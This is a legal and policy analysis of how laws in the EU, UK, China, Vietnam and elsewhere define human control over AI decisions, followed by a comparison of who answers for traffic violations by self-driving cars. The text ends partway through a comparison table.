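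The EU court answered that a credit score can itself be a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so the score affected the applicant significantly. The EU court also reasoned that if only the bank made a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

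The ruling means a drafter can't identify the decision just by finding the last human signature. Suppose a hospital's software sorts chest X-rays into "urgent" and "normal", and nobody reads the normal ones for a month. By the court's reasoning, the sorting is probably the decision that matters to a patient with an early tumour, even if a radiologist eventually signs every report.

It is less clear how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. One check is how often the lender's decisions differ from those the score alone would produce. A rate near zero is suspicious but not conclusive, because the employees may have looked carefully and agreed with the score.

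### Requiring approval before the decision takes effect

An approval rule lets the machine do the work but requires a person to approve or refuse the result, which suits court filings and diagnostic reports. The cost grows with the number of cases. At five minutes per application, a lender with 10,000 applications a day would need about 830 hours of reading a day, or some 110 full-time reviewers. To save money, an employer is likely to cut the five minutes to a few seconds, so the rule needs some test of whether reviewers actually examined the cases they approved.

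Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a narrow approval rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two-person check does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum work where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, although false matches in these areas can be among the most damaging.

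The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* tries to define real involvement by treating a decision as solely automated when it had "no meaningful human involvement". A decision therefore still counts as solely automated if an employee only passes along the system's score. *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, breaks the test into three questions: whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and whether meaningful human involvement is missing.

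The Act doesn't define "meaningful", so much depends on the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance for consultation, including *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, which summarises the regulator's position for employers, says the human must take an active and genuine part, be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority to change the outcome. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the UK, adds that a review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

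These tests cover authority and part of the item on time from the six-item checklist. They cover motive less fully. A recruiter who may overrule the software but must explain every departure from its ranking to a manager could formally pass, even though that requirement discourages overruling it.

Despite its wording, the UK test of meaningful human involvement mainly determines when a company must provide safeguards, not whether it may automate a decision. The old UK Article 22 largely prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, as Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains. The new provisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026, mostly permit them. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change: "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A company can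 therefore usually make these decisions without meaningful human involvement, but it must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide a human if they ask. The strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which matters to anyone who wants to automate a medical decision.

This gives companies a reason to overstate their reviewers' role. If the reviewers' involvement counts as meaningful, the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply, and the company doesn't have to run an appeals process. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (ICO, 2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

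A right of challenge takes much less human work than approval because a human reviews only disputed cases. It works for a refused loan, where the applicant knows about the refusal and can apply again. But a patient whose scan the software wrongly rated normal has no reason to challenge the result until the disease has progressed.

The parallel rules for law enforcement data, headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), let the minister make regulations that declare whether human involvement is meaningful in specified cases. Such regulations would give a police force more certainty than guidance does, but a minister could also use them to declare a token check meaningful without a new Act.

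### Requiring monitoring and a power to stop

Monitoring lets a system act faster than a person could approve each step, and it lets one person oversee many cases. But some harm happens before anyone reacts, and the overseer has to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong. Monitoring therefore suits processes that deteriorate gradually or give a warning, and that can stop without causing a new danger.

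Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are the most complete general rule of this kind. They divide the work of human control between the *provider*, which puts the system on the market under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses the system in its business or public duties. Both articles apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, and must deliver it in such a way that the overseers can, as far as appropriate and proportionate:

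- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

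The two articles cover the checklist's knowledge, authority and competence requirements well. Neither mentions time, unless a court reads it into "support", and neither addresses overseers who are worse off if they intervene. They also set no minimum standard for overseers' performance, so a deployer could train its staff properly, give them a working stop button and still have overseers who miss most errors. A regulator could use the word "effectively" in Article 14 to challenge this, but it would have been better to require evidence that overseers catch errors.

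Neither article applies yet because the EU postponed both. According to National Law Review, the amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A separate grace period covers systems already on the market.

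The articles also cover less of driving and the professions than their wording suggests. The AI Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly, although the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Software that helps a judge research or apply the law is usually high-risk, but a lawyer's chatbot normally isn't. Diagnostic software often qualifies as a high-risk medical device. So a European drafter who wants a human-control rule for taxis or law firms can't assume the AI Act already provides one.

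### Naming a company that must answer

The remaining form does not require a human at the controls. The law names who must pay or face a penalty and lets that party decide how to prevent harm. This rule works at any speed, and victims don't have to work out which engineer or supervisor made the mistake. The company can compare the costs of a remote supervisor and better sensors and buy whichever prevents more accidents, a choice a legislature is poorly placed to make.

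The weakness of making a company liable is that it pays only after the harm. A company may decide that paying for a few injuries is cheaper than preventing them, and a small one may go bankrupt before it pays. Company liability also doesn't help someone who wants a person to hear their side. This form suits driverless cars better than courtrooms, provided that a regulator can also take the cars off the road and insurance covers the company's liability.

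Under Article 29(2) of Vietnam's AI law, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate the victim even if everyone managed and used the system according to the rules (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, the government's English translation). The deployer is exempt only if the victim intentionally caused all of the damage, or in cases of force majeure or emergency. After paying, the deployer may ask the provider or developer to reimburse it, "subject to any agreement between the parties".

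Allowing contracts to exclude reimbursement could remove much of the software company's incentive to correct errors. A small provincial clinic that licenses diagnostic software from a large company will probably have to accept the company's standard contract, which may contain such an exclusion. The clinic would then pay for errors that only the company could have corrected. A drafter can prevent this by making the company liable to the victim as well, or by making such exclusions unenforceable against small deployers.

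### Two Chinese proposals and a Vietnamese law

Two drafts of a general AI law for China show how much a principle's effect depends on its connection to a penalty. Both are proposals by Chinese scholars, not government bills, and have no legal force.

The earlier draft is the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Its Article 4 calls on those who develop, provide or use AI to "ensure that humans can continuously supervise and control AI". It doesn't specify which humans, or what they must be able to do. Article 4 also has no fine attached, and the general penalty clause, Article 61, covers only Articles 34 to 51.

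The enforceable version is in Article 50. The model law would create a "Negative List" of AI products that need a government permit because of the harm they could do. Providers of listed products would have to ensure that humans can intervene or take over "at any time" while the product runs automatically. Under the penalty clause, a provider that refuses to correct a breach of this duty could be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000 at the 2024 exchange rate), and in serious cases up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. The managers and staff directly responsible could also be fined.

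Article 50 is a demanding monitoring rule. Its "at any time" requirement is easy to meet for software that writes advertisements, but it might be impossible to meet for a car at motorway speed, because a person who can take hold of the wheel at any moment may still not be ready to drive.

The later draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has a weaker principle and stronger individual rights. Article 9 requires developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up "human supervision and audit mechanisms". Although it is headed "Principle of Human Intervention", it gives nobody a power to intervene. Article 55 is more definite, requiring providers of "critical" AI to give users the means to supervise the product effectively.

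Article 35 is closer to GDPR Article 22. People and organisations whose rights AI may significantly affect can demand an explanation, reject a decision made solely through AI, and ask the provider to redo it "with the participation of human beings". If the provider refuses, it must give reasons, and Article 40 lets the person sue. Article 35 is stricter than the European rule in having no exception for contracts or consent. But participation is a low standard, because an employee who reruns the software and forwards the same answer has arguably participated.

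The draft also separates AI providers from AI users, and Article 35 puts the duty on the provider, so a person may have to ask a company that can't change the decision. If a bank uses a scoring product bought from a technology company, the bank looks like the user. The technology company can recalculate the score, but it can't grant the loan. A similar problem arose in reverse with SCHUFA, where the bank could grant the loan but couldn't explain the score.

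Zhang and colleagues come closest to a ban in their rules for particular sectors. Under these rules, AI output may serve only as a "reference" for administrative acts, judicial work and medical treatment, and an employer may not punish or dismiss a worker solely on the basis of AI. Italy's law on the professions likewise confines AI to a supporting role. The rule for autonomous vehicles, by contrast, requires permits, safe vehicles and users who follow the manual, but doesn't reserve any driving decision for a human.

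The 2024 draft's general penalty clause covers any violation of the law, so a regulator could in principle enforce Article 9. That is better than leaving the principle out, although a company could fairly ask what exactly it had failed to do. In the 2023 draft, the penalty for developing listed AI without a permit cites Article 32, which covers the public's right to ask for clarification, instead of Article 24, which contains the permit requirement. Someone would presumably have caught the error before enactment, but if not, a court might refuse to impose a fine under a clause that cites the wrong duty.

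Official Chinese rules are narrower. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), a draft from the industry ministry (MIIT) and other state bodies that became final in April 2026, directed ethics committees to check whether end users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operations" of a system. The committee can refuse to approve a project that fails. The check comes before the system is finished, when a redesign still costs little. China's draft traffic law covers automated cars separately.

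Vietnam has gone furthest in writing the broad principle into binding law. Article 4 of its AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires human oversight and the capacity to intervene "over all decisions and actions" of AI systems, whatever their risk. Read literally, this covers every message a spam filter deletes. The clause may be workable, because making intervention possible is much easier than actually intervening, but it would be hard to tell when a low-risk system breaches it.

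The narrower articles are more useful. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it for human oversight and intervention, and the deployer to preserve the ability to intervene while using it. Under Article 27, AI may not replace the authority and responsibility of public decision-makers, who must answer for how they review and use its results. Article 7 forbids anyone to obstruct, disable or falsify human oversight mechanisms. Article 7 is a good model because an inspector can prove that someone broke it. A company that disconnects a stop button or backdates its review records has violated the rule, even if no one was harmed.

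The law leaves the detailed administrative penalties to the government. It also extends the compliance deadline for systems that were already running, to 1 March 2027 in most fields and 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance.

### Britain's call for humans to keep control

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of the House of Commons that countries should agree on a core principle: "humans must always retain control over AI systems". As Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four "guardrails":

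- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, so the control at issue is mostly over how companies develop their most powerful models, and only indirectly over what a taxi or a diagnostic tool does day to day. But the principle refers to "AI systems" without qualification, and in the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister asks for control "at every level". That could mean control of the model, the company, the product or each decision.

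The first guardrail resembles a monitoring rule but lacks almost everything such a rule needs. "We" could mean the developer's staff, the customer or a government. The announcement names no decision that humans must make themselves, sets no time within which they must be able to step in, and provides no penalty. It promises details of new international standards from the UK's AI Security Institute before the next G20 meeting, which may fill some of these gaps.

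Burnham presented the call as the start of a conversation, so it would be unfair to judge it as a statute. The gaps may still last a while. Britain will put international agreement before its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In September, the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had already listed the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections.

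Monitoring may not even be possible for the systems Burnham has in mind. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute warns that capabilities could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control them". If that happens, a legal duty to monitor would require something nobody knows how to do. The law could then forbid companies to train or release such a system until they can show that they control it. Naming a company to pay for the harm would be a poor substitute if the harm were too large for any company to repair.

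### Rewriting "humans shall retain ultimate control"

Suppose a health bill contains the sentence "Humans shall retain ultimate control over AI systems", and the drafter has to make it enforceable for clinics that use AI to draft chest X-ray reports. A report can usually wait for a radiologist, and an error can be fatal, so approval is a reasonable form. The clause might read:

> 1. A clinic may release an X-ray report drafted by an AI system, or rely on an AI system's rating of an X-ray as normal, only after a radiologist has examined the image and approved the report or rating.
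> 2. The radiologist must hold a current licence, have passed a test on that system within the past year, and sign the approval by name. The health regulator sets the test, which must include planted errors.
> 3. The radiologist may change or reject any draft, require a second reading, and suspend the clinic's use of the system until the medical director has investigated. The clinic must act on these decisions at once and may not penalise the radiologist for making them in good faith.
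> 4. The clinic must give the radiologist at least as much time for each image as radiologists in the test needed, on average, to find as many abnormalities with the system as without it. If a patient cannot wait, the treating doctor may use an unapproved draft, but a radiologist must review it within 12 hours.
> 5. The clinic must keep the image, the draft, the final report, the radiologist's name, and the times of opening and approval for ten years.
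> 6. A clinic that breaches any of these duties may be fined up to 2% of its annual revenue. A radiologist who approves a report without examining the image commits professional misconduct, unless the clinic denied them the time required by paragraph 4.

The numbers are placeholders, and a legislature would need evidence before setting them. It could leave them to regulations, which are easier to update when the software improves, but a future minister could then quietly lower the standard.

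Paragraph 1 names two decisions because of the SCHUFA problem. If it covered only signed reports, a clinic could let the software choose which images a radiologist saw. Paragraph 3 gives the radiologist the powers in Article 14 of the AI Act and requires the clinic to honour them, so that the stop button isn't one of the pseudo-options Sterz and colleagues describe.

The time rule in paragraph 4 is the most unusual part because it links reading time to a test instead of setting a fixed minimum. A fixed minimum of three minutes, for example, would be too long for some images and too short for others, and staff could let the clock run while they did something else. The test gives the clinic a reason to choose software whose mistakes are easy to spot. If no reading time makes radiologists with the system as good as those without it, the clinic can't lawfully use the system for this purpose.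 The test could still be misleading, because people who know they are being tested tend to read more carefully.

The penalties follow the ordering of responsibility, authority and ability that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed. The clinic controls the schedule, so it is penalized when the schedule makes careful reading impossible. The radiologist is penalized for not looking at an image they had time to examine. Under the original wording, a prosecutor would have had to persuade a court that one of them had failed to "retain ultimate control", and each could have blamed the other.

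The rewritten clause requires radiologists to examine every normal X-ray, so the software saves much less labour than it could. A country with very few radiologists might sensibly choose a different form, in which the software releases normal results itself, a radiologist checks a random sample every week and can suspend the software, and the clinic compensates patients for any missed disease. That would change paragraphs 1 and 4 and leave most of the rest unchanged.

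For a driverless taxi, the first paragraph would have to name a much earlier decision, such as whether the fleet may carry passengers in heavy rain.

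## Who answers for a car that drives itself

Traffic law assumes that every car has a driver, so it rarely has to trace responsibility to an earlier decision. The police stop the car and ticket whoever is behind the wheel. When software drives, lawmakers have to make someone else responsible, and they have not all chosen the same party.

### The rule that every vehicle has a driver

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, usually called the Vienna Convention, sets common traffic rules for its members. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Under this rule the driver is the obvious person to blame, so the treaty needed no rule on who answers for a car that nobody is driving.

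A 2016 amendment to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic allowed driver-assistance systems, broadly on condition that they met UN technical rules or that the driver could override them or switch them off. The convention still required every car to have a driver. Eight governments, including those of Belgium, France, Russia and Sweden, therefore proposed a new Article 34 bis, set out in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). Under this article, the driver requirement is "deemed to be satisfied" while the vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and with the country's own law on operating such vehicles. The UN notified members in January 2022 that the amendment had been accepted, according to the treaty record in the UN's *CHAPTER XI*, and it took effect that July.

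The word "deemed" in Article 34 bis means only that a country no longer breaks the treaty by allowing a car to drive itself. The article doesn't make the software or the manufacturer a driver. According to the explanatory memorandum, no country has to accept automated vehicles, or prevent their use, merely because another country allows them.

The convention removed the driver without naming a replacement, so each country has to name one in its own law. Britain is a party to the convention and must comply with it, as the UK government (2021) acknowledged. China, Japan and the United States are not parties, but their traffic laws developed around the same assumption.

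### China's draft traffic law

China's Road Traffic Safety Law dates from 2004, and lawmakers amended individual provisions in 2007, 2011 and 2021, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress began its first reading of a full revision. Chapter 6 of the draft is entirely about automated vehicles. An earlier proposal, gov.cn's *道路交通安全法（修订建议稿）* (2021), had no such chapter. Most of the draft's 170 articles deal with ordinary matters, such as electric bicycles, abandoned cars and people who exercise in the road. 法治日报's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026) lists the main changes.

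The legislature published the draft on 28 August and gave the public 30 days to comment, as 紫牛新闻's *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定* (2026) reported. Chinese laws usually go through three readings, and no second reading had been reported by early December, so everything below could still change.

Article 95 defines an automated-driving vehicle as one that continuously performs all of the dynamic driving tasks in place of the driver, under the conditions it was designed for. A driver-assistance function helps the driver with part of those tasks. The dividing line is therefore between levels 2 and 3. *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (刘, 2026) quotes Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor, who describes the two as completely different kinds of technology.

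Under Article 95, the ordinary rules apply to an automated vehicle when its self-driving function is off, and to any car that has only driver assistance. Responsibility can therefore change during a trip. If the owner speeds on the way to the motorway, the owner gets the ticket, but if the owner then activates the system and the car speeds by itself, the ticket goes to the company that made or imported the car.

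Under that second rule, in Article 97, the traffic police deal with the manufacturer or importer as they would otherwise deal with a driver. The Chinese phrase, 接受处理, is closer to "submit to being dealt with" than to "handle the matter", the wording in the unofficial English translation, *Draft Revision*. The English wording could suggest that the company deals with its own violations.

It is much less clear how the police can penalise the carmaker, because Chinese traffic penalties are designed for human drivers. A driver who runs a red light pays up to 200 yuan (about $29) and loses six of the twelve points on their licence, and losing the points is usually the harsher penalty. A car company has no driving licence, so it may face only the fine. In that case, a fleet that ran 1,000 red lights in a year would cost its maker up to 200,000 yuan, probably less than the salary of one experienced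 engineer. Article 103 leaves the handling of violations to later rules from the public security ministry and other departments, which may well set stiffer penalties.

Zhang Li, a law professor quoted by 安 (2026) in *自动驾驶将正式入法*, thinks that being "dealt with" should above all push the company to improve its technology, rather than punish it. Article 101 supports this view better than the fines do. It requires the authorities to assess the risks of automated driving functions and lets them order a company to suspend or stop using a system that endangers traffic. They can also require recalls and repairs.

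#### Who has to prove what

A company that thinks a violation had nothing to do with the automated driving function has to prove it. This is sensible, because the company designed the system and holds most of the data, while a traffic officer may have only a photograph of a number plate. A company might succeed by showing that the person inside grabbed the wheel just before the junction, or that someone had tampered with the brakes.

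But the burden shifts only if the function counts as activated, and the draft doesn't specify who must prove that it was. A manufacturer can claim that its system was off, which would make the human the driver under Article 95. *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任* (武, 2026) reports industry concern about systems that exit just before a crash. If liability depends only on whether the system is active at the moment of the violation, a system that switches itself off one second earlier shifts responsibility from the company to a person who may be reading a book. A drafter could close this gap by treating the system as active for a fixed period after it asks the human to take over, unless the human has done so.

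The word "manufacturer" is also ambiguous, because robotaxi firms often put their own software and sensors into cars that another company builds. If the police go to the carmaker, it answers for code it didn't write and perhaps can't change. The two firms can agree by contract on who pays, but the law was meant to put pressure on whoever can fix the fault.

#### Activation, insurance and advertising

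Several of the draft's duties apply before anything goes wrong. Automated vehicles must pass a qualified body's test of whether they follow the traffic rules before a company gets permission to make or import them. The company must also ensure that the automated driving function cannot be activated outside its design conditions, so a warning in the manual is not enough. If a system designed for dry roads switches on in a snowstorm, the company has broken Article 96 even if nothing goes wrong.

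Article 99 extends China's compulsory motor insurance to automated vehicles and encourages makers, importers and owners to buy commercial cover as well. It leaves the details to the State Council, China's cabinet. According to 武, four government departments set more specific rules for an earlier pilot scheme in 2023, making the organisation using the vehicles primarily responsible for accidents and requiring at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) of liability cover.

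Under the advertising rule in Article 102, companies must truthfully tell customers the conditions in which the automated function works, and may not describe or promote the product in ways that don't match those conditions. They must also train owners and supply manuals and videos that ordinary people can follow. These duties relate to the knowledge item on the checklist.

Zheng Zhifeng expects the draft to stop companies from exaggerating. That may be optimistic for cars with only driver assistance, which have caused most of the trouble. Article 102 is about the design conditions of an automated driving function, and a level 2 car has no such function, so a firm that sells level 2 cars as "intelligent driving" could argue that the article doesn't apply to it. Other rules may cover the firm. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports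 that the government had already prohibited ambiguous terms of this kind in August 2025. It would still be simpler to put both prohibitions in one article.

### What Chinese scholars find missing

Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the chapter, supports making companies answer for driving systems when they are active. Zheng said it would be neither fair nor reasonable to keep the burden on someone who is no longer driving. But Zheng notes that the chapter mainly settles administrative responsibility, meaning who deals with the traffic police. It does not fully address compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

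Article 91, the draft's general rule on compensation, was written for human drivers. After the compulsory insurance has paid, the "motor vehicle party" compensates an injured pedestrian who was not at fault. It pays less if the pedestrian was partly at fault, and no more than 10% if it was not at fault at all. Suppose a level 3 car hits someone who stepped into the road carelessly, while the car's owner was lawfully looking at a phone. The owner seems blameless. Unless the motor vehicle party includes the manufacturer, the pedestrian may get 10% of the remaining loss from the owner and have to prove a software defect to get more.

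Zhang Li thinks it is too early for this law to settle such cases, which would require adding manufacturers, service operators and system developers to the list of people who can owe compensation. This view has some merit, because a rule written too early may assign responsibility to a party that stops mattering as the industry changes, but waiting harms the people who get injured in the meantime.

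Zheng Fei worries most about the handover from the system to the human. The draft doesn't specify what legally counts as taking over, how quickly a person must do it, or how well. If the system creates a dangerous situation and the car crashes just after the human takes the wheel, a strict activation test would still treat the human as the driver. Zheng also warned, in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026), that automakers could deactivate systems or tamper with data after an accident to escape liability.

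The law also sets out few duties for users. Article 96 forbids anyone to alter the automated driving function without authorisation, but Zhang Li asks about people who use a car that someone else has hacked. Zhang also wants companies to monitor the person inside a level 3 car, so that the car slows down or pulls over if that person falls asleep. Zheng Fei wants a separate provision on drivers' duties when they use level 2 assistance, which now comes with most new cars. The law currently treats them like any other drivers, and the courts have had to work out what that means for someone who isn't touching the controls.

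### The drunk passenger who was still the driver

In September 2025 a court in Zhejiang province convicted a man named Wang of dangerous driving, although he had been asleep in the passenger seat. After drinking, Wang had switched on the car's level 2 assistance and moved out of the driver's seat. An illegally installed device imitated the grip of hands on the wheel, so the car kept driving with no one supervising it. It stopped near the destination and blocked the road, where passers-by found Wang and called the police. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports a sentence of one month and 15 days of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan.

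According to Shangbao (2026), the legal issue was whether someone not physically controlling the car could be guilty of this offence. China's Supreme People's Court published the case on 13 February 2026 as a "guiding case", which lower courts are expected to follow in similar circumstances. A former judge quoted by the Supreme People's Court Monitor calls such cases "de facto binding". The court held that driver assistance "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject" (translation from AFP's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*, 2026) and that the driver is still the one who "actually performs the driving tasks".

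In the last part, the court was describing a duty, not what happened. Nobody performed the driving tasks that a level 2 car leaves to a human, which was the danger. Wang was the driver because the law required somebody to watch the road, and Wang had set the car going and defeated the mechanism meant to check that somebody did. Tracing gives the same result, because Wang had earlier decided to drink, fit the device and set off.

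The ruling and the draft law agree that the human remains responsible at level 2. The wording of the ruling that AFP and Xinhua quote concerns only assisted driving, but Caixin summarises it more broadly, as leaving human drivers with primary responsibility "until full autonomy is achieved". If a court read the ruling that way, it would conflict with the draft, which makes the company responsible for traffic violations from level 3, well short of full autonomy.

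The case would be harder if Wang were drunk and asleep in a level 3 car with the system active and no tampering. Under Article 97, the company would be responsible for any red light the car ran. But a level 3 car may need a human to take over, and a drunk person can't be relied on to do that. The chapter on automated vehicles has no rule on whether the person inside must be sober. A court could apply the general drink-driving rules if it decided that a person sitting ready to take over counts as driving.

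### Britain's immune user

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role called the *user-in-charge*. This is someone who is inside an authorised vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not doing so because the automated feature is engaged. The user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, and commits no offence if, for example, it runs a red light.

They keep the rest of a driver's duties. They have to be fit to drive, so someone in Wang's position in Britain could not use the immunity to excuse being drunk in a level 3 car. They are also responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts, and they lose the immunity if they ignore a takeover request until its time runs out. The duties they keep are those they can still control, such as staying sober, while the immunity covers things they can't control when they aren't steering, such as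 the car running a red light.

The company that answers for the driving is the *authorised self-driving entity*. It may be the carmaker or the software developer, as long as one company takes responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps meeting the legal test for self-driving. That test requires the car to travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it in order to intervene. The company must also be of good repute and have enough money. The authorisation names the company before the car is on the road, which avoids most of the Chinese draft's difficulty with the word "manufacturer".

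Some journeys have no user-in-charge because the car is empty or carries only passengers. These journeys also need a *licensed operator* to look after the vehicle while it is in service. A robotaxi in London could have one company answering for how it drives and another for what happens when it breaks down in a bus lane. The same firm may do both jobs, but the law treats them separately.

When an automated car does something that would be an offence if a person were driving, the Act calls it a "traffic infraction". The regulator can investigate and then fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but nobody gets a ticket. One bad turn can therefore lead to a change in every car with the same software, which a penalty on a passenger could not achieve.

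Almost none of this protects or binds anyone yet. The Act leaves much of the detail to secondary rules, including a statement of safety principles that sets out how safe the cars must be and that must aim for at least the level of careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. In December 2025 it asked for evidence on much of the remaining detail. It also decided to bring forward permits for small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026. Until a company holds a full authorisation for a car, the person in the driver's seat has no immunity, regardless of what the seller told them.

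### American notices and federal bills

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver. Self-driving cars complicate this division because running a red light is both a traffic offence and a possible product defect. It can concern both a city police officer and the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, which is already investigating Teslas for running red lights.

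California's police used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke the rules. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law known as AB 1777 has let officers issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." The notice carries no fine, but it gives the Department of Motor Vehicles a record of how the company's cars behave. The department can restrict the company's permit if the record is bad enough, and its freeway ban on Waymo shows that it is willing to use that kind of power.

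The notice suits a company better than a $200 ticket would, at least if the department reads the notices and acts on patterns in them. If it doesn't, a company whose car runs a red light has less to fear than a human driver who does the same. California's definition of "manufacturer" is also more helpful than China's because it treats a company that installs automated technology in a car someone else built as the manufacturer, so a notice for a Waymo goes to Waymo.

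Two bills in Congress would regulate self-driving cars, but neither is mainly about who gets the ticket, which would still be largely up to the states. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require companies to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their system is safe enough. It would also let each company sell up to 90,000 cars a year under an exemption from the ordinary design standards, up from 2,500, and limit what states can demand of a vehicle's design and performance. Senator Ed Markey's Stay in Your Lane Act would make manufacturers define the conditions their systems can handle and keep the cars within them, much like Article 96 of the Chinese draft. Either bill would have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027.

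If Congress did stop states from setting performance rules, the states' remaining power over self-driving cars would depend largely on how those rules were distinguished from traffic law. A state that suspended a fleet for running red lights could say it was enforcing its traffic code, and the company could reply that the state was regulating the software's performance.

### Japan's plan and the UN's unfinished instrument

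Japan has allowed level 3 cars since 2020. Its Road Traffic Act treats using the automated system as driving, so the person in the driver's seat remains the driver but may look away from the road while the system is working properly. Since 2023, driverless level 4 services have needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, and the permit holder must arrange supervision of the vehicles.

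*车主开辅助驾驶倒头大睡，日本拟将自动驾驶责任延伸至软件与AI开发方* (人间百味集, 2026), a short social media post, reports that in late 2026 Japan was planning to extend responsibility for automated driving to the developers of the software and the AI. The post gives no details of the plan, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the general direction. The details matter because making a developer pay compensation for faulty code is a fairly ordinary extension of product liability, while prosecuting its engineers for traffic offences would be a new kind of rule.

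There are good reasons to hold the developer of a driving system responsible too. A carmaker that buys the system may not be able to inspect it, and the developer may be the only firm that can correct it. But adding developers without ranking their responsibility against that of the carmaker and the operator could lead each party to assume that another is checking, as happened with the X-ray reports. Britain's approach of making one named company responsible for the driving seems safer, and that company can then recover its costs from the developer.

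No international rule settles who answers for a car that drives itself. The UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, which oversees the Vienna Convention, has a group of experts drafting a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022) records that France, Germany and Sweden supplied the basis for the group's plan of work. By late 2023 the group was revising its terms of reference, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *UNECE 7th session of the Group of Experts*. Another meeting was scheduled for December 2025, according to the UN's *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025).

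The slow progress is understandable, since governments that haven't settled who answers for these cars in their own countries will struggle to agree with each other. Technical rules have moved faster. The UN adopted its first global safety regulations for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Those rules will make it easier to sell the same car in many countries, but who answers when it runs a red light will still depend on the country.

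### One red light under five laws

Suppose a level 2, a level 3 and a level 4 car each run a red light with their driving automation switched on. Nobody is hurt, nobody has tampered with anything, and each car has any approval the law requires. The level 2 and level 3 cars have someone in the driver's seat, and the level 4 car is a taxi with that seat empty.

| Law | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 taxi |
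|---|---|---|---|
| China (draft) | Driver | Manufacturer or importer, unless it proves that the violation was unrelated to the system | Manufacturer or importer, on the same terms |
| UK (Act not yet fully in force) | Driver | Authorised company, before the regulator; the user-in-charge is immune | Authorised company for the driving; licensed operator for its own duties |
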